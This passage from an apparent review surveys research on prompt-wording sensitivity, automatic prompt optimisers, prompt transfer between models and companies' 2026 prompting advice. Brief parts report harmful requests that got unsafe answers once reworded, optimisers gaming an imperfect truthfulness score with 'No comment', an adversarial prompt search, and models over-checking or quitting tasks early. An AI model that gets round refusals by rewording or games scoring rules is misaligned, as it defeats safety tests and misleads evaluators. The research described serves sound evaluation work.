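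Removing the answer sentence lowered the strictest pass rate by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but barely affected how often the majority answer was right. The sentence seems to have made the models more consistent without making them better at finding the right answer. It may not fully explain the drop, however. According to the team's online summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), the polite and commanding prompts kept the sentence but did no better than the prompt without it.

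Politeness made no significant difference to GPT-4o's pass rate at any of the three standards. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" at the lowest standard. The effects on single questions were far larger. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 points more often with "Please" than with "I order you", and a different question 63 points less often. With 100 runs of each prompt, chance would give such a difference a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so the largest swings were almost certainly real. The temperature of 0 may have exaggerated them, because at that setting a tiny shift between two nearly tied answers can change the result of almost every run. As in Wharton's tests of threats and tips, it was hard to predict which wording would suit a particular question.

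A small example shows how such swings can vanish from an average. Two prompts are tried on the same ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 |
| Prompt B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | 7 |

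The spread in average scores is zero, but the prompts give different results on six of the ten questions. Wording therefore matters to a customer whose request resembles question 1, even though a researcher comparing averages could reasonably conclude that it doesn't. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews measures of both kinds of sensitivity, in the average and on individual questions, and a report of only one is incomplete.

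### How much of the spread comes from marking

Some of the earlier spreads in scores may be due more to the scoring method than to the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, point out that many studies used rigid scoring rules. Some rules require an exact string match, while others compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options instead of scoring a written answer. Either kind can miss a correct answer when a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

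One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and marked the answers by the usual rules and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Given the question and the correct answer, the judge decided whether the model's reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

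For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues scored answers with rule-based software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the results were about as stable as the judge's. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a study of four models and 140,000 outputs, supports their explanation. It found that differences in accuracy between layouts depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer. Kojima and colleagues' unstable result on StrategyQA fits the same pattern.

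This reply considerably weakens the older evidence, because Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on the reasoning tasks. Rigid marking is still fair when only an answer in the right form is usable, as with the shoe shop's software.

Some sensitivity to the template remains even with better scoring. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark was the same every time for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. Almost half the GPQA questions were therefore marked right with some templates and wrong with others, so Hua and colleagues understate the effect on that benchmark when they present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

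The 52% is also easy to overinterpret. If each template independently had a 5% chance of changing a question's mark, only 54% of questions (0.95¹²) would keep the same mark throughout. The GPQA answers came from Gemma 2, a small model that was presumably guessing at many of these questions, and rewording a prompt can easily change a guess.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Newer models often score about the same on questions with a clear answer, however the prompt is worded. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned an expert role and a method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this close to 100% can't vary much, but two small models that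 scored only about 60% also varied by no more than 1.5 points, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain the stability. The stability is more impressive because the prompts differed in more than wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects with a wider range of changes. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change. These are the averages over the six:

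| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did almost no harm to Claude Opus 4.5's performance, but typing errors still lowered it. The GPT-5 results probably show that model at its worst, because it had almost no time to reason. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer, so rewordings by people could do more harm. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but a case counts even if only two nearly equal models swap places.

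Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts. One comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the other from models getting the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. The second part was about half the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so the second part also includes any variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

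Wording matters much more when the instruction sets an exact requirement for the output. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked up to 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, to answer 100 simple requests in an exact number of words. A program counted the words, so no judgement was involved. The first and last rows below come from a test of eleven models, and the middle rows from a test of nine:

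| Instruction, where N is the number of words | Answers of the right length | Change from "Answer using exactly N words" |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | +0.7 points |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | −20.5 |

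Few people would write the last of these, but the third is ordinary English. The clumsy "Do not fail" did as well as the plain instruction, so negative wording doesn't explain the pattern. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the plain instruction scored 49.5% and 49.2% in two separate collections. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first.

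Open-ended writing can also be sensitive to rewording. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how far it departs from life on Earth. Across prompts that used synonyms for words such as "imagine" and "creature", the average score of Mistral Large 4, a model released in October 2026, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97. Each average covers only ten responses, so part of the gap may be chance.

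Rewording hardly changes some other behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about whether to protect a living being first and found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices.

More reasoning helps only a little in the studies that tested it. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points, and by 2.4 points when it wrote out its steps. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested three open models from 2026 by having them score texts on different rating scales. At higher effort settings, their scores depended slightly less on the scale, but Qwen3.8 27B became more sensitive to a change in the scale's range.

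These studies use different tasks and prompts from the early ones, so they can't show exactly how far sensitivity to wording has fallen. The evidence suggests that clearly paraphrasing a question with a known answer now makes little difference to a strong model's average score. Changes to a prompt are more likely to matter when it asks for an exact length or a creative task, or when the changes are careless typing errors.

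### Evaluations that rest on one prompt

A comparison between techniques needs several wordings of each. Suppose rewording a prompt moves its score with a standard deviation of three points. If a researcher compares one wording of a new technique with one wording of the baseline, the gap between them will have a standard deviation of 4.2 points from wording alone. With ten wordings of each, that standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. Adding questions or runs does not reduce this error if the wordings stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly argues that averaging over prompts does not remove the effects of the choice of model, temperature and scoring method, so a researcher has to vary these too or report how much they matter.

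The same problem affects measurements of behaviour. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models endorse a claim when the prompt asserts it confidently. The effect was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 points, depending on the prompt design. All three designs showed the effect, but a report based only on the first could have given a figure about twice as high as one based only on the third.

The average may be the wrong measure for safety tests, because someone seeking dangerous help can try many wordings and needs only one to work. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request had a standard version and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The average rate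 of unsafe answers ranged only from about 8% to 13% across the five versions. But of the requests that got a safe answer in the standard version, 5% to 13% got an unsafe answer in at least one other version.

When Zhou and colleagues sent the standard wording to two of the models five times, no safe result became unsafe, so repeating one prompt would not have exposed the problem. Models also newly refused 6% to 18% of harmless requests in at least one reworded version. A safety test with one wording can therefore miss both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

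A model that judges answers needs a prompt of its own. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies with 12 different prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range remained when the judge prompts differed only in surface wording. The models judged most and least safe kept their ranks, but those in the middle often swapped. Hua and colleagues' judges were much more consistent, probably because they had a correct answer to compare with. Harmfulness is less clear-cut, and the largest disagreements in Zhang's tests concerned copyright, where it is debatable whether a close paraphrase does harm.

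Zhang's results show that two laboratories using different judge prompts could report very different rates of harm for the same replies. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't establish which prompt was right. To make such differences visible, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that safety studies publish their exact prompt templates, the number of variants they tried and the rule they used to combine the results.

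## Experiments on automatic prompt search and on moving prompts between tasks and models

It is hard to predict which wording will score best, so some researchers use programs called prompt optimisers, which try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score. The resulting prompts often outperform simple hand-written ones, but their advantage over carefully written prompts is smaller. A prompt tuned for one model can also lose much of its gain on another.

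### The search loop and its final test

Most prompt optimisers work in roughly this way:

1. Propose several candidate prompts, usually by asking a language model to write them.
2. Run each candidate on training questions with known answers, and score the results.
3. Keep the best candidates, ask for variations on them, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Test the winner on held-out questions, which played no part in the search.

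Skipping the last step overstates the gain. Suppose 50 prompts would each sort 70% of all possible return requests correctly, and the shoe shop scores each prompt on 100 past requests. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the 50 scores vary independently, the best will be about 80% on average, which looks like a ten-point gain even though all the prompts are equally good. On new requests, the winner would score about 70%. Using the same 100 requests for every prompt makes the false gain smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

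*What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) compared the gain on the questions used to choose a prompt with the gain on held-out questions across 45 searches. The first gain was larger by only 2.0 points on average, but by 7.7 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and by 6.5 on the science test GPQA. On two mathematics datasets, the held-out gain was larger.

### APE and OPRO

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which has a model write instructions and then selects the best. They showed a model five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked what instruction could have produced the outputs. They collected about 50 guesses, scored each by its accuracy and kept the best. With InstructGPT, which is now obsolete, the selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones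 on all 24 tasks in one set and 17 of 21 in another. The human instructions described the tasks accurately, but they were not chosen from 50 attempts as APE's were. Asking the model for variations on its best guesses improved the results only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step". The best prompt they found was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". It raised InstructGPT's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%.

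OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, relies more heavily on repetition. In the GSM8K experiments of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, each round worked as follows:

1. Show a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, along with three sample problems.
2. Ask it eight times for a new instruction that would score higher.
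3. Score the new instructions on about 260 training problems.
4. Add them to the list and start the next round.

A full run of 200 rounds could involve 1,600 instructions and more than 400,000 answers. These are some of the test results for PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023:

| Instruction | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| APE's winner | 58.8% |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8% |
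| Break this down. | 79.9% |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

APE's best instruction had improved on "Let's think step by step" with InstructGPT, but scored 13 points lower than that phrase here. OPRO's gain was smaller on another Google model, text-bison, where its best instruction scored 68.5% and "Let's think step by step" scored 64.4%.

The repeated rounds helped. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test. Within six rounds, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. However, the published results show the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the test questions had some influence on the selection. With 1,319 test questions, this could inflate the eight-point gain a little but not explain all of it.

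OPRO also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of 23 harder tasks with PaLM 2-L. Some of the winning prompts contain information that this baseline lacks. In a task about humorous changes to film titles, one winning instruction explained that a funny edit should sound similar but have a different meaning. Extracting such information from the training examples is a benefit of the search, but a person who understood the task could have supplied it too.

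### DSPy and GEPA

With DSPy, a programming framework introduced in 2023, a developer specifies the inputs, the outputs and a scoring rule, and an optimiser fills in the prompt. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes this as treating prompt text as something a program can learn. One DSPy optimiser, BootstrapFewShot, runs the model on training questions and turns its successful attempts into worked examples. Another, MIPROv2, proposes instructions and sets of examples, and uses a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth testing.

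OPRO's optimising model sees how well each earlier instruction scored, but not why it failed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, added the reasons:

1. Choose a prompt from a pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few training questions, and record the model's working, the scores and any feedback, such as an error message.
3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to diagnose the faults and rewrite the prompt.
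4. Run the new prompt on the same questions, and discard it unless it does better.
5. Score a surviving prompt on a separate selection set and add it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt that does not have the best average score. Suppose the selection set has four return requests. Prompt A gets the first three right, prompt B gets only the fourth right, and prompt C gets the first two right. GEPA drops C because A also gets those two right, but keeps B because only B gets the fourth right. It then picks A for revision three times in four and B one time in four, matching the number of requests each leads on. With the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores on four benchmarks by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

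Over six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. GEPA also raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Retraining Qwen's weights by reinforcement learning raised it only to 48.9 and took 24,000 attempts per benchmark, compared with at most about 7,000 for GEPA. But reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on the AIME mathematics competition.

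The starting prompts were very plain. For one step in a question-answering system, the prompt was to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version added that the first search had already found some documents and that the new query should look for what was missing. An engineer who knew the system could have written that, but the main comparison includes no carefully hand-written prompt. A search can also return a worse prompt than the one it started with. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2.

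### Optimisers in 2026

Newer methods mostly refine the feedback. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026), the optimising model requests a report on the current prompt's failures, then uses it and earlier reports to revise the prompt. The revised prompts scored up to 12.9 points higher than the initial ones on three reasoning tasks.

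*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimisers on eight models, with separate sets of 559 chess puzzles for training and testing. Some combinations of optimiser and model improved, some did not change and some got worse. Every search began from one sentence asking for the best move, and Lesort and colleagues note that they were not testing whether search beats the strongest manual prompts.

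Two other experiments did compare GEPA with hand-written prompts. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from hand-engineered prompts for a model that reviews another model's tool use. Scores rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the benchmark and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another. The prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599, which would add about $10 per thousand requests at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

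*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested a DeepSeek reasoning model on competition-style mathematics. GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%, while manual prompt engineering gained a statistically insignificant 2.0 points. Responses took 30% less time with GEPA's prompt. Some of the gain in accuracy came from telling the model how to write its answers so that the marking rule would accept them, for example as exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from a single search, so another might have found a better or worse prompt.

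### The Star Trek prompt

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, first tested encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" on GSM8K. They combined openings, task descriptions and closings into 60 system prompts for three open models, and no phrase helped in every case. They then had each model tune its own prompt with DSPy. The highest-scoring prompt from Llama 2 70B asked for help to "plot a course through this turbulence" and began the answer as a "Captain's Log". They concluded that an affinity for Star Trek seemed to improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

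Their held-out results don't support this. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to find it and 52% on 50 others. On those other questions, the model scored 60% with no system prompt, and all 60 hand-written combinations scored at least 56%. The Star Trek prompt got four fewer questions right than no system prompt, which could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the framing did harm either. In the largest experiment, with 100 evaluation questions, the tuned prompts beat no system prompt by four points on one model and trailed it by one and three points on the other two. Battle and Gollapudi favour the optimiser partly because they average its scores on the evaluation questions with its scores on the questions it was tuned on.

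They present the results as surprising because an experienced person would have expected such prompts to fail. Intuition is a poor guide to which phrase will score best on a particular set of questions. But an optimiser keeps whichever prompt scores highest on a small sample, whether or not it makes sense, so a strange prompt may have won by luck.

Agrawal and colleagues provide better evidence that odd text can affect performance. They reversed GEPA's scoring rule to search for harmful prompts and found one that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into a normal instruction. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on held-out AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

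### Twenty hours of tuning by hand

Schulhoff and colleagues recorded an expert's work on a difficult prompt as part of their survey of prompting techniques. The expert, who was also the survey's lead author, wanted a model to detect entrapment, a sign of suicidal crisis in which a person wants to escape an unbearable situation but sees no way out. Trained coders had labelled 221 posts from an online support forum. The expert used 121 for development and kept 100 for testing.

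The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment) and recall (the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The work took 47 steps and about 20 hours. The model did not use the clinical meaning of entrapment, so the expert added a description. The model then gave mental health advice instead of a label, and he had to switch to another version of GPT-4. With his first working prompt, the model flagged every post that showed entrapment, but three-quarters of the posts it flagged were false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40. Adding ten labelled examples raised this to 0.45.

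He next added an email from a professor about the project's goals and, by accident, later pasted it in twice. His best prompt contained the doubled email and ten examples with reasoning that the model had generated. It reached an F1 of 0.53, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38. He then tried to tidy it up and improve it:

| Version of the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best prompt, with the email twice | 0.53 |
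| Twenty examples instead of ten | 0.49 |
| Email once | 0.45 |
| Names in the email replaced with other names | 0.45 |
| No email | 0.39 |

Schulhoff and colleagues could not explain why repeating an email or keeping the original names would help. Some of the differences may be noise, since rerunning the same prompt could change F1 by 0.04 even at temperature 0. Removing the second copy of the email lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.74, but this is a difference of at most four posts, because the first prompt's results imply that the development set had at most about 30 posts showing entrapment.

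A more serious problem was an instruction to flag only explicit statements of feeling trapped. The expert had added it to reduce false alarms, but clinical experts later found that people often express this feeling indirectly. Missing someone at risk is also probably worse than a false alarm, although F1 weights precision and recall equally.

Finally, DSPy searched for examples over 16 rounds, using the description of entrapment but neither the email nor the mistaken instruction. The best prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts, much better than the expert's prompts. Its precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952 are consistent with finding 20 of 21 posts showing entrapment and raising 32 false alarms. DSPy ran on a different version of GPT-4, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference. Schulhoff and colleagues also found that combining automated search with human revision worked best.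 The study covers one expert and one task, but it shows how long a skilled person can spend on changes with no predictable effect.

### How much of a gain transfers

To measure prompt transfer, it helps to compare three scores on the new model or task:

share of gain kept = (transferred score − baseline) ÷ (score tuned for the target − baseline)

Suppose a plain prompt scores 60 on a new model, a prompt tuned for that model scores 72, and a prompt transferred from the old model scores 63. The transferred prompt keeps 3 of the 12 points gained by tuning, or 25%. This share is negative if the transferred prompt scores lower than the plain one.

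Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini without changing them. Their scores give these shares:

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Tuned on Qwen3 8B | Tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 156% |
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 89% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 72% |
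| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 41% |
| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 33% |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 19% |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 74% |

The figure for HoVer exceeds 100% because the "tuned" prompt is only the best that one prompt search found. The share is also unreliable when tuning gains little, because a small change in any score then has a large effect on it. Still, the prompts kept most of their gain where they could give instructions for an unfamiliar procedure, such as what to look for in a second search, and kept less of it in mathematics.

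### Moving prompts between models

Other studies had less success moving prompts between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved GEPA prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one text supports another. The effect was mostly neutral or negative, with an average loss of 1.4%. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tuned a prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that hand-written chain-of-thought prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both algebra and science. Its scores are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, so some of these differences may be only one or two answers.

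Prompts cut to the minimum that works for one model may transfer especially poorly to others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened worked examples as far as possible for each of six models, then tried each model's prompts on the others. The version made for Qwen 2.5 32B did not work on any of the other five models, while the larger Qwen 2.5 72B worked with most of the prompts made for others. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompt rankings agreed only weakly across models (a Kendall's W of 0.238) and the best templates did not transfer even within a model family.

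However, prompts can transfer between models in the same family. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts that help Gemini 2.5 Flash with a bracket-matching task. These prompts also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 72.5% to 80% and Flash-Lite's from 42.5% to 47.5%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured how much worse a transferred prompt performs than one tuned for the target model. On the programming test HumanEval, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own. GPT-5 scored 97.0% with Llama's best prompt and 99.4% with its own. This measure leaves out each model's score with a plain prompt, so it doesn't show whether the transferred prompt was still better than a plain one.

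PromptBridge aims to adapt prompts from one model to another without a new search for every task. It tunes prompts for both models on a few practice tasks, has a language model describe how the two models' prompts differ, and uses that description to rewrite other prompts. Wang and colleagues report that when prompts were moved to o3, this improved results by 27% on SWE-Bench and 39% on Terminal-Bench, compared with using the old prompt unchanged. The main alternative is to tune a new prompt directly, which requires test data for the task.

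Some parts of a prompt seem to transfer between models better than others. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while rules for structured output and formatting specific to one provider needed changes. For the shoe shop, the 30-day limit should therefore transfer more reliably than a trick that makes one model produce valid JSON.

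### Moving prompts between tasks

OPRO's GSM8K prompts also helped on two other sets of math problems. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 95.3% on MultiArith and 54.3% on AQuA, compared with 85.7% and 44.9% for "Let's think step by step". The prompt tuned for text-bison gained four to six points on both sets, although it had only tied with "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K. All three benchmarks consist of math word problems, so the transfer is modest. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, worked examples from a commonsense test were much less useful for arithmetic than worked examples from arithmetic.

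*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company's move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which tested how prompts transfer between models and between tasks. The paper reports that the old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved it. With prompts tuned by MIPROv2, the model made fewer errors on the company's basic test, partly because it more often said it didn't know, but the same prompts lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA.

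### Does search make hand-written patterns obsolete?

Battle and Gollapudi advise against tuning prompts by hand for all but the smallest models they tested, and the expert's 20 hours make that advice appealing. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that automation matched expert prompts with 97% less manual iteration. But that was on a task with 128,000 labelled cases, and many prompt writers have no labelled cases.

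Search also needs a scoring rule that measures what the user wants. When Zhou and colleagues searched for prompts that made answers more truthful, some of the highest-scoring prompts led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but rarely useful. A person can read the winning prompt and may notice the trick, as the title of *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) suggests. That paper ran GEPA with scoring rules that were imperfect substitutes for the real goal. The shoe shop could easily score ACCEPT and REFUSE decisions, but it would struggle to write a rule for a good apology.

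The amount of data required varies. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) used 25 training and 25 validation examples for each set-up, and kept them out of the final evaluation. A prompt tuned on so few examples can score much lower on new ones. In Battle and Gollapudi's tests, Mistral 7B's tuned prompt scored 52% on the 25 questions used to find it and 24% on 25 others. With 100 questions in each set, the scores were 43% and 39%. Running the whole search several times would show whether a gain depends on one lucky prompt, but it multiplies the computation required. A new model may also require another search.

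Automatic prompt search could be worth the expense for a shop that sorts thousands of returns a day and has records of past decisions, but not for someone writing a single email. Hand-written patterns can also give a search a better start. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests with PaLM 2-L, searches that began with "Let's think step by step" scored higher throughout than searches that began with a blank prompt or "Let's solve the problem".

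## Evidence from deployed products and coding agents

Published experiments on prompting usually test older models than the ones people currently use. Companies that run AI products write prompts for the newest models, and in 2026 several of them reported that much shorter prompts worked at least as well as the long ones they replaced. Their accounts cover real work, but they seldom include a control group, most of the tests behind them are private, and the companies are usually selling the product or model they describe. Researchers have run controlled tests on one kind of production prompt, the instruction files that coding agents read. In those tests, general guidance about a software project had little effect on whether agents succeeded, while instructions for specialised procedures often helped a great deal.

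### What AI companies now advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as of November 2026, links to nine separate guides for the company's recent models. Its general advice for all of them is familiar, such as being specific about the format and constraints. But Anthropic tells developers to treat any technique that names a particular model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

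The models need separate guides partly because they have different faults. The guide to Claude Opus 5 covers over-verification, or checking work more than the task requires. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, sometimes stops a long task too soon, ending with a list of what remains or giving up at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. The company suggests adding a passage to the system prompt that asks the model to persist, especially at low or medium effort. The same passage might worsen the behavior of a model that already does too much.

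OpenAI has gradually moved towards recommending shorter prompts. *A practical guide to building with GPT‑5* warned only that prompts written for earlier models "won't always translate directly". The later *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advised developers to describe the result they wanted and let the model choose how to reach it. Older prompts often spelled out steps because earlier models needed the help, and OpenAI said that keeping those steps could make the newer model's answers mechanical.

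Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, quotes OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6 that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. They also cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of runs, the prompts or how OpenAI chose the sample, so these large gains may come from starting with unusually bloated prompts.

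In OpenAI's September 2026 post *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher argues that models now handle ambiguity so much better that overly specific guidance "can now hinder results where it previously helped". Much of the post concerns skills, sets of instructions that a coding agent opens when a task calls for them. The agent chooses between skills by reading their names and descriptions. If a developer installs too many, OpenAI's coding agent Codex shortens the descriptions to fit, which makes the right skill harder to pick. If a skill for moving a database to a new structure has a vague description, the model may open it for any task that involves a database.

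A shared instruction file may also not suit everyone's agent, because the people working on a project may use different models. Provencher warns that guidance that helps OpenAI's smaller models, Sol and Luna, may constrain Astra too much.

OpenAI recommends deleting some text from prompts, but its *Using GPT-6* also offers developers several paragraphs to add. With these, developers can tell the model, for example, to finish reversible work before asking for approval, to write in paragraphs instead of lists, or to give a user's instructions priority over a skill's. OpenAI wrote the paragraphs to correct tendencies it had seen in GPT-6 Astra, and it tells developers to evaluate them on their own work.

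Prompting advice about testing can reverse quickly. According to Provencher, earlier models needed prompting to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra runs them anyway, and the old instructions can lead to unnecessary testing. OpenAI now supplies prompt text that tells the model not to write tests for small, reversible changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the same instruction to check work raised some coding models' scores and lowered others'.

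### How Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt

The best-known case of a company shortening its own prompt is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company cut the system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu had discussed the change with Willison, a software developer and blogger, at a conference earlier that month.

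Shihipar's main explanation is that the old prompt constrained the model too much. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it wrote strong rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, and accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong. One rule was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This prevented many incorrect comments by older models, but it was bad guidance when complex code needed a longer explanation or a user liked comments. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match how heavily that code is commented.

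Rules from different places also contradicted each other. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code, they found single requests that included instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

Wu told Willison that the old prompt had a similar problem with checking. It told Claude to always verify changes to the part of an app that users see, which made little sense when a user wanted a quick fix to one line of text. The team replaced the rule with an explanation that testing the server alone often can't show what the user will experience, followed by a request to run the app after larger changes. Wu criticised the new version too, because it doesn't define a large change and small changes may also need testing. Her general advice is to look for cases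 where an instruction would be wrong, since the model receives it every time.

Examples were also removed. Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 benefited from many examples, but that newer models produced more creative output than the examples they were given. Willison replied that giving examples was one of his top prompting tips. The change is consistent with the controlled tests in which worked examples no longer helped strong models with reasoning problems.

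The 80% figure overstates how much guidance Anthropic removed, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. Instructions for code review and verification went into skills that Claude can load when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. Claude Code had also gained an automatic memory. Anthropic therefore tested all these changes together with the shorter prompt.

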